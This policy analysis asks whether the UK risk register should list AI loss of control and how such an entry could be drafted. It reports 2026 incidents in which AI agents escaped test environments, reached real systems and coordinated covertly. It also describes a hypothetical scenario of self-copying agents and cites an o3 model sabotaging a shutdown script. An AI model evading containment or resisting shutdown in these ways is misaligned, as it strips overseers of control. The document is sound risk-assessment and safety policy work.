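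Three days later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several such cases, including ones that OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. In each case, people gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details about its environment, and left it to work for hours or days. Some agents got around technical controls, and one exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. Some reached real systems they weren't supposed to access. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels their operators hadn't intended. Some agents also tried to get real people to do things for them.

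Narayan gave several reasons not to exaggerate this. All the incidents arose in testing or development, where researchers were trying to find or extend the models' limits. Some researchers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and the Institute had intentionally allowed internet access. Other tests had faulty settings or tasks that could not be completed as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and still acted on that premise after they reached the real internet. According to Narayan, existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

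These caveats are a good reason not to treat the incidents as a narrowly avoided national emergency, but they are less reassuring about the future. The people who failed to contain the agents included staff at two leading AI companies and the government's testing institute, who should have known more about best practice than almost anyone. Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards. If better containment by the operator would have prevented the incidents but the victims' ordinary defences did not, the public depends heavily on how careful AI developers are.

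The incidents meet only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted outside their operators' control, but people seem to have regained control without much difficulty. The Institute, for example, stopped all relevant activity once it detected its own incident. The incidents are better described as near misses, which the Blackett panel wanted officials to study.

Officials should be careful about extrapolating from these incidents. Small and large solar storms have the same physical cause, but an agent that escapes a badly configured test may or may not be a small version of one that disrupts a country. The incidents are fairly good evidence that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions and get past technical controls, but almost no evidence of how often people would be unable to stop the agents.

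The incidents also came too late for the July register to show how departments judged them. Departments had probably finished their assessments for that edition by the spring, and most of the public discussion came later.

### The government's response

The government began to prepare for accidents with AI agents without waiting for a register entry. Narayan's September statement includes £115 million from the defence budget for two new programmes, one for AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving agents. The National Cyber Security Centre had published advice in August on deploying agents securely. The AI Security Institute was tightening limits on internet access in its own tests and monitoring them in real time.

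In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government would also establish a specialist capability for major incidents involving agents, and that it could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those that governments are designed to handle. The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to such an incident.

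The October announcement also names loss of control, which it describes as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from this risk. Ministers will also look at how organisations could report near misses. This is a change of attitude, since the government had declined a House of Lords committee's proposal that energy companies report near misses. But the government had not yet decided what the law would require.

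On 29 November, the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister with a more serious warning about the growing risks. The letter (AI Security Institute, 2026), which the government published the next day, concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, but it found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. It thought AI was much closer than a few months earlier to being able to improve itself without human involvement.

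Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, responded by calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, but he did not announce a risk register entry. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Budget had also added £500 million to test advanced AI, fund AI-powered cyber defence and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

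This attention makes an entry more likely, but it could also make one seem unnecessary. Antimicrobial resistance had a five-year strategy before it was listed, and there is little evidence that listing it changed much. A minister could reasonably argue that AI does not need an entry because it already has funding, a specialist institute and a Cabinet committee.

The counterargument is that even if a central team of specialists could shut down an agent or trace what it has done, a hospital would still need to know how to treat patients if it had to disconnect its computers for a week. Local resilience forums would need an entry in the national assessment to plan for this. The new response team will also need a scenario to work out how many people and what equipment it requires. If officials write that scenario to the register's standard, they will have done much of the work for an entry.

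### From trigger to listing

The earlier cases of severe space weather, antimicrobial resistance and "digital resilience failure" give some idea of the delay between a trigger and a public listing. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Officials cited the lessons of that outage when they added digital resilience failure to the 2026 register.

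| Hazard | Trigger | Public listing | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe space weather | volcanic ash cloud, April 2010 | January 2012 | 21 months |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Chief Medical Officer's call, March 2013 | March 2015 | 24 months |
| Digital resilience failure | CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | July 2026 | 24 months |

If officials took the same amount of time after the July 2026 incident, AI loss of control would enter the public register between April and July 2028.

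The CrowdStrike case is the closest in subject to AI loss of control, but probably the easiest of the three. Officials had just seen the hazard happen, so they could ask airlines and health services what had failed and how long repairs had taken. Infosecurity Magazine describes the new entry as a CrowdStrike-style mass outage. On the guide's chart, it has a "significant" impact and a 5–25% likelihood, in the same square as severe space weather. No AI incident has yet provided comparable evidence of nationwide damage.

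Space weather is a better comparison in one respect, because it had caused no recent disaster in Britain. But officials could base its worst case on a real storm. An adviser inside government argued for taking antimicrobial resistance seriously, as the AI Security Institute now does for AI. Antimicrobial resistance was already killing people, yet it got only a partial listing.

The estimate also depends on which event officials treat as the trigger. The July incident is a sensible choice because it was the first of the summer's cases to attract wide attention.

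| Possible trigger | Listing after 21–24 months |
|---|---|
| Parliamentary question about loss of control, February 2026 | November 2027 to February 2028 |
| OpenAI incident, July 2026 | April to July 2028 |
| Minister's statement to Parliament, September 2026 | June to September 2028 |
| AI Security Institute's letter, November 2026 | August to November 2028 |

The February question is the weakest candidate because it apparently prompted no new work. The November letter most resembles the Chief Medical Officer's call because it came from the government's own experts. The dates differ by only nine months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

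### When the next editions are due

A hazard can enter the public register only when the government publishes an edition. The last three came out in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026, 17 and 18 months apart. At that pace, the next edition would appear in December 2027 or January 2028, and the one after between May and July 2029. No edition would come out between April and July 2028, the period estimated from the three intervals.

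The CrowdStrike outage happened six months before the January 2025 edition, which was evidently too soon for a new entry, so the public listing had to wait until the next edition, in July 2026. The 24 months between the outage and the listing are therefore mainly an upper limit on how long officials needed, and they may have finished the assessment long before July 2026.

If AI loss of control were listed in the next edition, it would appear 17 or 18 months after the July incident. That would be faster than any of the three precedents, but it seems achievable. Space weather entered the classified assessment in 2011, at most 19 months after officials first discussed it, even though they had to form an expert group beforehand. The government already has AI loss-of-control scenarios and an institute with more than 100 technical specialists. If departments again need a few months between finishing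 their assessments and publication, they would have to complete the entry by about autumn 2027. If they missed that edition, the public might not see an entry until mid-2029.

These dates are less precise than they look because they are based on only two gaps between editions. Rowe's *UK risk register digest* puts the gap before the 2023 edition at three years, and the guide's only commitment is to updates "at appropriate intervals". The Cabinet Office's review of the NSRA method, which takes effect from 2027, could delay the next edition if departments have to redo their assessments. It could also improve a novel hazard's chances of being listed if the new method relies less on likelihood.

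The classified assessment could change much sooner, because departments now update risks one at a time. Officials might add loss of control to the NSRA in 2027 and share it with local resilience forums months before the public register mentions it. The date of the NSRA entry would matter more for preparation than the date of the public one. But AI researchers outside government would struggle to check the scenario until the public version appeared.

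### How much three cases can tell us

The three intervals are a poor basis for a forecast. Even if they were a random sample of similar cases, a fourth interval would have only about a 50% chance of falling between the shortest and longest of them. The cases also differ in almost every way that might affect the timing, so the similarity of their intervals may be a coincidence.

A more serious problem is that all three hazards got listed. A hazard that officials rejected has no interval to calculate, so these cases can't show how likely a listing is. Some scenarios on the 2011 reserve list may never have reached the register. In April, *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) announced a request for an entry on foreign control of digital services, but the request has not succeeded so far.

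AI itself is a counterexample. Applying the same 21–24 months to the complaint about artificial general intelligence in the Lords debate of January 2023 would have given a listing date between October 2024 and January 2025, but the January 2025 register still treated AI as a chronic risk. The complaint was much weaker than the evidence from summer 2026, but so are many of the events that advocates might hope will persuade officials.

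Loss of control could be listed faster than the precedents were, for several reasons. The Prime Minister is personally involved, the minister responsible for the subject attends Cabinet, and a more damaging incident could make an entry urgent. But officials may decide that the chronic assessment and the existing cyber entries cover it well enough, or they may struggle to agree on who should own it. The precedents give no basis for weighing these factors against each other. A public entry around the start of 2028 is plausible, and one in 2029 would not be surprising, but it is also quite possible that there will be none by then.

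AI is also changing much faster than the register. Narayan's September statement cites AI Security Institute tests showing that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued from July 2026, the tasks would be about 12 times as long by January 2028 and nearly 150 times as long by July 2029. The likelihood of loss of control doesn't rise in proportion to task length, and the trend may not last. But if a department waited for better evidence before writing its first scenario, the evidence could keep going out of date. It would do better to write an early version with low confidence and revise it every few months, which the present system allows.

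## Drafting a register entry for AI loss of control

No department has published a register entry for AI loss of control. Like any other entry, an early version would need a form, a scenario, scores for likelihood and impact, supporting evidence and an owner. The table outlines a possible draft and the main alternatives for each part. The scores are illustrative, and an expert panel would need to replace them.

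| Part of the entry | Possible draft | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Form | standalone acute risk, listed among accidents and systems failures | variant of a cyber risk; part of the chronic AI entry |
| Scenario | AI agents disrupt hospitals, councils and payments for four weeks | contained incident; permanent loss of human control |
| Likelihood | 1–5% over five years, with low confidence | a two-year window; no score |
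| Impact | 4, "significant" | 5, "catastrophic" |
| Evidence | expert judgement, near misses and warning indicators | wait for a record of serious incidents |
| Owner | the department responsible for AI policy | the Cabinet Office |

### Defining the hazard

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The paper also cites a much broader definition from a 2025 US Senate bill, which includes AI systems that behave contrary to human instruction or operate beyond their intended scope.

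Under the Senate definition, loss of control already happens regularly, so its likelihood would be close to 100% and planners would learn nothing from the score. A register entry needs the narrower definition, and the harm also has to be national in scale.

Legislators and regulators already use the term "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address it. They analyse loss of control as a matter of degree, and a department choosing a scenario would have to do the same.

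### Choosing the form

The main argument for a standalone acute entry is that responders would have to act within hours, even though nobody had attacked the country. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Assessors can't use the register's method for malicious risks in these cases, because it starts from an attacker's intent.

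The UK government's 2025 register already separates accidents from attacks with similar effects. It has one entry for a cyber attack on a retail bank and another for a technological failure at one, and similar pairs for gas and electricity. It also lists the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. This is a fairly close analogy to AI loss of control, because in both cases professionals are working with something hazardous and it gets out.

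The role of human decisions in AI loss of control is a good reason to list it as an accident, but a weak reason to leave it out of the register, which includes dam failures and chemical explosions that also follow from human decisions. An article in The National Interest (2026) objects to treating AI as a hazard independent of people, arguing that AI models "are not forces of nature". It notes that in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the test environment it escaped from and given the agents a tool that let them reach the internet.

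Adding a variant to an existing cyber risk would be quicker than writing a new entry, and many of the precautions are the same, such as keeping backups and being able to disconnect a system. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials add a variant if its impacts would be substantially different or it would need significantly different planning. Loss of control arguably qualifies because there is no attacker to deter or arrest, and the company that runs the AI agents would probably help to stop them.

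However, the cyber entries are a poor fit. Assessors would have to score intent where there is none, and would assess the risk over the two-year window used for malicious risks. Averaging could also hide a severe variant. The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that the register rated the combined impact of cyber attacks on infrastructure as "moderate", although it rated a total failure of the electricity grid, which such an attack might cause, as "catastrophic". If officials want to include AI loss of control as a variant of an existing risk, they could add it to the new entry on digital resilience failure, which covers systems breaking down without an attack.

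The case for keeping loss of control in the chronic AI entry is that it may develop slowly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think it is most likely to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over economic and social decisions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, they describe a model that first withholds information, then misleads people and then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time.

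Emergency responders could do little about a decade of growing dependence, so the chronic entry suits that process. But a slow build-up can end in a sudden failure. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks, and the 2025 register describes AI as having implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Officials could therefore keep the trend in the Chronic Risks Analysis and list the sudden event separately, as they do for climate change and floods.

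### Three possible scenarios

The scenario largely determines both scores, so it is the most important choice in the entry. The table compares three levels of severity.

| Scenario | Precedent | Probable scores | What planners could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident: agents enter several companies' systems, and operators stop them within days | the incidents of summer 2026 | likelihood 5, impact 1 or 2 | little, since the companies could handle it themselves |
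| Prolonged disruption: agents interfere with essential services for weeks | some of its steps have occurred | likelihood very uncertain, impact 4 or 5 | prepare hospitals and councils to work without affected systems |
| Permanent loss: people can never regain control | none | likelihood unknown, impact 5 | little, since there is no recovery to plan for |

A contained incident is clearly plausible but too small for a register entry. The steering group that approves new risks looks for an impact that would be a major challenge to responders, and an entry about a few compromised companies would add little to the existing cyber scenarios.

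For prolonged disruption, the department would have to write a specific scenario. Suppose a company in England uses several hundred AI agents to maintain software for hospitals, councils and payment firms. The agents misinterpret a goal, get past their access limits and copy themselves to other companies' servers. Each time engineers remove some copies, others regain access. Organisations disconnect their systems as a precaution. Hospitals cancel operations and keep records on paper, councils pay benefits late and some card payments fail. Engineers take four weeks to find all the copies and rebuild the systems.

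Several parts of this scenario have already happened on a small scale. In 2026, agents broke out of test environments, and in one case hundreds of them coordinated for days. Agents have not yet repeatedly regained access over several weeks despite determined efforts to remove them, so experts should concentrate on how plausible that step is. The setting is less important, because the guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry allows a scenario to be set in a particular place without implying that the risk exists only there.

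Many AI researchers worry most about permanent loss of control, but the department would probably have to leave it out of the reasonable worst case, which must exclude "highly unlikely extremes". No one has defined that phrase numerically. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, which the register prints beside its own, "highly unlikely" means 5–25%. Officials can't mean that here, because they would then have to exclude a pandemic. In practice, the owner and the expert panel have to judge what is plausible.

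Officials would have reasonable grounds for including the contained incident and the prolonged disruption in the register and excluding permanent loss of control. Under the guidance, a scenario should be supported by intelligence, data or precedent. There is precedent for the contained incident, and a department could base the prolonged disruption on known failures of AI agents and computer systems. The case for permanent loss depends mostly on theoretical arguments about systems more capable than today's. Each register entry also describes what the country needs to respond and recover, and recovery from a permanent loss of control is impossible by definition.

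Excluding permanent loss of control from the register would not show that it is impossible, or even especially unlikely. The AI Security Institute has warned ministers that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. If the register covers only a four-week disruption, another official document should cover the permanent case, possibly a classified assessment concerned mainly with prevention. Nuclear war may be a precedent, since the contents of the 2025 register include a nuclear miscalculation "not involving the UK or its allies" but no nuclear exchange that does involve them.

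*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a way to connect the levels. It matches three classes of severity to specific scenarios and separates response (containing and neutralising the system) from resilience (making infrastructure less vulnerable to catastrophe). Resilience work for the middle scenario would also be useful in a worse one, but a response plan might fail, for example if engineers coordinate through an online service that the agents have compromised. The entry could therefore include a harsher variation in which the agents interfere with the recovery.

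### Asking experts for a likelihood

The department can't count past cases of prolonged disruption by AI agents, so it would have to ask experts. Structured expert elicitation does this in a way that reduces the influence of reputation and group pressure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one version, the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously over several rounds, see how their peers reasoned, and can then revise their answers.

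Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group used this method with 272 AI experts, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 24 risks, from privacy loss to weapons. The experts thought each risk was more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance. "Catastrophe" here means over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

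Officials shouldn't take such figures at face value. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 0.90^18 × 0.95^6, or 11%, so the experts' answers would imply a chance of 89% or more of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The real figure should be lower because the risks overlap. A high figure is also less surprising given that a bad hurricane season can cost $100 billion. But the researchers asked about each risk separately, and people who give 10% to each may not believe the combined figure. A department should show its experts the combined figure and let them revise their answers.

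Agreement between experts can also be misleading. Most AI specialists read the same papers and know of the same incidents, so 50 similar answers may amount to only a few independent opinions. The choice of panelists can influence the result too, since someone who works on AI safety probably thinks the risk is higher than someone who sells AI software does. No one can check forecasts of AI catastrophes against outcomes the way weather forecasters can check theirs the next day.

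It helps to divide the question into steps. Suppose the experts expect 20 serious escapes by AI agents worldwide over five years. They think 1 in 20 would reach essential services in Britain, and that in 1 in 40 of those cases people would fail to regain control for several weeks. The expected number of national disruptions is:

20 × 1/20 × 1/40 = 0.025

That is about a 2.5% chance in five years, within the 1–5% band. The chance is about 18% if all three estimates are too low by a factor of two, and 0.3% if they are all too high by the same factor. Moderate errors in the same direction could therefore put the score anywhere from 2 to 4. This approach lets everyone see which step they disagree about and update the total when there is new evidence on one step.

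### The Australian exercise

In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors applied a version of the British method to AI. *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission to a government consultation, reports a survey of 64 experts in fields including AI, cyber security, national security and law. For each of five threats, the experts were asked whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

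| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least 55% likely to cause "moderate" harm | Harm would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which pursue the right goal badly | 78% | 71% | not reported |
| Unauthorised agent actions, in pursuit of the wrong goal | 80% | 47% | 9% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download and modify | 86% | 52% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 42% |
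| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 54% |

*The figures are the share of experts who gave each answer.*

The experts thought loss of control was the least likely of the five threats but the most dangerous. The Strategist's article on the exercise, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), puts the likelihood at 10–20% over five years. It concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences on the British scale.

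That comparison is too strong. Under the British method, assessors estimate the likelihood of one specific scenario and then the impact of that same scenario. In the Australian survey, experts estimated how likely loss of control was to cause any harm above a low threshold, and separately how bad the harm would be. An expert could reasonably expect a small incident within five years and also think the worst incidents would be catastrophic. Combining the two answers gives a catastrophe the likelihood of a much milder event.

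The Australian threshold for "moderate" harm was lower than the name suggests, starting at about 9 deaths or 20 million Australian dollars (roughly £10 million). Britain calls this level of harm "limited" and scores it 2, while its "moderate" level starts at 41 deaths. A single expensive computer failure could meet the Australian threshold.

The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on what fraction of these events would be catastrophic. If the 10–20% estimate is right and half of the events would be catastrophic, the chance is 5–10%, which is still in the same band as a pandemic. If only one in ten would be, the chance is 1–2%. The survey doesn't provide this fraction, because the 54% in the last column is the share of experts who chose "catastrophic", not the probability of a catastrophe.

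The severity question may also have caused confusion. Good Ancestors and The Strategist describe some of the harm as annual, whereas a British impact score applies to a single event. A thousand deaths spread over a year of minor failures would be closer to a chronic risk.

The organisers also had a policy goal. Australians for AI Safety's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), used the results to argue for an Australian AI Act. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI companies, and the organisers' goal doesn't make their answers wrong, but a department would want a panel that sceptics had helped to choose. The exercise is most useful as evidence that experts are willing to fill in the British scales for AI. Its likelihood figure is a reasonable starting point for a broad class of incidents but probably too high for the four-week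 disruption. The exercise also predates the incidents of 2026, which might lead the same experts to give higher figures.

### Two years or five

The assessment window could change the score even if everyone agreed on the yearly chance. The table converts some illustrative yearly chances the same way as the solar storm figures, with likelihood scores in brackets.

| Yearly chance | Five years | Two years |
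|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% (3) | 1.0% (2) |
| 1% | 4.9% (3) | 2.0% (3) |
| 2% | 9.6% (4) | 4.0% (3) |
| 0.5% at first, doubling every year | 15% (4) | 1.5% (3) |

If the yearly chance is 0.5% or 2%, shortening the window from five years to two moves the entry down one band. (At 0.5% a year, the two-year chance is just under 1%.) At 1% a year, the entry stays in the same band. The window again matters most when the yearly chance is growing.

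AI loss of control does not fit neatly into either of the periods over which UK officials assess risks. They assess malicious risks over two years. In 2023 they moved non-malicious risks to five years because, in the government's words, these can be "assessed with confidence over a longer timeframe". AI loss of control is not malicious, but it can change as quickly as malicious risks, and few people could confidently describe what AI agents will be able to do in five years.

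With a two-year assessment period, experts would be judging systems similar to those they already know, so their estimate would probably be more accurate. Officials could also renew it often. But a low two-year score could discourage preparation that takes longer than two years, such as replacing old hospital systems or training staff to work without them.

Five years is the better choice for the published score because it follows the existing rule for accidents and lets planners compare the entry directly with digital resilience failure and a national power outage. The department could give the two-year estimate in the text, along with its assumptions about how fast the risk is growing. If the five-year figure were much more than two and a half times the two-year figure, readers would know that the assessors expected the risk to rise.

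The window also depends on separating accidents from attacks. If someone deliberately releases an agent to cause damage, the event is malicious even if that person later loses control of the agent. Officials should score it under the cyber entries, or they could count it twice.

### An impact score with a ceiling

A score of 4 seems reasonable for the four-week disruption, because digital resilience failure has similar effects and scores 4. The new entries for cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems score only 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but each describes an attack on one sector. A loss of control that also stopped the electricity or water supply could score 5.

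The scale gives the same score to all outcomes beyond that point, so an event that killed 2,000 people would receive the same impact score as one that killed everyone in the country. This problem affects other risks too. The UK government's 2026 guide gives the top score to both a pandemic and a failure of the water supply. A research scale from MIT FutureTech goes much higher. Its fourth level, "severe", covers up to a million deaths, and there is another level above it.

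The ceiling on impact scores can reverse the ranking that expected deaths would give. Suppose one version of an AI disaster has a 2.5% chance of killing 2,000 people, and another has a 0.05% chance of killing 2 million. Expected deaths are 50 for the smaller disaster and 1,000 for the larger one. Both score 5 for impact, but the smaller disaster scores 3 for likelihood and the larger one only 1, so the larger one looks less urgent on the chart.

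For most emergencies, the ceiling on the impact scale does little harm, because a hospital preparing for thousands of casualties would do much the same whatever the final total. The ceiling matters more when ministers use the chart to decide how much to spend on prevention. The department could therefore state in the entry's text how much worse the event might become and whether the damage would be reversible. Adding a sixth level for AI alone would make the entry impossible to compare with the others.

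### Indicators that could support a rating

Instead of waiting for a disaster, officials could track signs that one is becoming more likely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the developments that would precede an attack and then watch for them. The authors propose seven indicators for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its operators did not intend
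- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring computing power, permissions or human help without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- gradually losing safe behaviour after release

They find examples of all seven, but some are more relevant to a national emergency than others. Resistance to shutdown is directly relevant, because the draft scenario depends on people being unable to stop the agents. In one experiment by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common, though some models still did it. Another example is a study that found security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 files of AI-written code. This is a real problem, but human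 programmers also write insecure code, and such flaws are weak evidence of whether an AI system would escape human control.

The paper also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers see the indicators only in experiments or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 requires several that follow a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm or at least three indicators in the same case. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large.

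The incidents of summer 2026 are hard to place on this scale. They began in tests, which suggests level 1, but some of the agents broke into real companies' systems, which a controlled test shouldn't allow. OpenAI's agents showed at least two of the indicators by coordinating through an unauthorised channel and gaining access to another company's platform. British officials could avoid this problem by recording where the effects occurred instead of where the agent was running.

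A warning level also can't be converted into a probability. Level 3 doesn't mean a 1–5% chance, and the number of reported incidents could rise just because more people were using agents or looking for problems. The most useful measurements for a likelihood score would match the steps in the earlier calculation: how many agents escape per million hours of use, how many reach essential services, and how long people take to notice and stop them. If the typical time to regain control rose from hours to days, the department would have good reason to raise the score.

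Somebody would have to interpret all this regularly. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes a council to do this. At each meeting, its members would write a classified report on what the warning signs might mean, how strong the evidence was and what officials still needed to find out. In Britain, the panel that reviews the register entry could do the same every few months.

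### Choosing an owner

The most natural owner is the department responsible for AI policy. It can set rules for AI companies, so it can reduce the likelihood of the event as well as prepare for the consequences. The experts in the Delphi study thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave the most responsibility to developers and bodies that govern AI, such as regulators. If a hospital's systems failed, the health department would manage the effects on patients, but it couldn't do much about how an AI company tests its agents.

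The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is the obvious candidate if it has inherited the former science department's work on AI risks. The science department had a central team for these risks, and guidance from the Government Digital Service encourages other departments to send the team their AI risk logs. The guidance mostly covers the government's own software projects, so the team may need new staff to plan for a national emergency. A business department might also hesitate to publish a frightening scenario about an industry it wants to attract.

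The Cabinet Office has more authority over other departments and already coordinates national emergencies. But it also runs the risk assessment, so as sole lead it would be checking its own work. It would be better as a co-lead, the role it now has for other risks that affect the whole system.

The AI Security Institute has the most relevant expertise and could write the assessment, as the Met Office does for space weather. It could also publish a broader assessment of its own, as UKHSA does for health, covering scenarios too specialised or too uncertain for the national register. However, the Institute can't tell hospitals or banks what to do, so a department should still be formally responsible. The space weather audit shows the problems that arise when several bodies share a risk and none of them leads.

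### Whether a score would be false precision

Some officials will object that any likelihood score for AI loss of control would be a guess presented as a measurement. Its dot on the chart would look just like the one for river flooding, even though the evidence behind it is much weaker. Ministers might move money from well-understood dangers to a speculative one, or dismiss the whole chart if they thought the number was invented. UKHSA's analysts had similar doubts about disease X and decided not to rate it.

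The objection is a good reason to publish a wide range with the score, which the register allows. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new digital outage entry has a likelihood of 1% to over 25% and an impact of moderate to catastrophic. For loss of control, the department could plot a likelihood of 3 with lines from 2 to 4, and state that it has low confidence in the result.

Leaving the hazard out is also a judgement, but officials don't have to explain it. To exclude loss of control as too unlikely, an official would need to believe that its yearly chance was below about 1 in 100,000, the general threshold in the older guidance. That is a much bolder claim than a range of 0.2–25% over five years. An official could instead exclude it for lack of evidence, without claiming that it is unlikely. But the list of risks under review is not public, so a council planning its exercises can't tell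 which reason applied and probably won't prepare for loss of control in either case.

A compromise would be to publish the scenario and its impact without a likelihood. The register has left entries off the chart before. The 2025 register removed the chart from its entry on malicious drones, and the 2026 guide mentions attacks on NATO allies, which the register describes but does not number on the chart. Local responders could still use the scenario to plan for four weeks without their normal computer systems. But without a likelihood, it would be harder to compare with other risks when departments compete for money.
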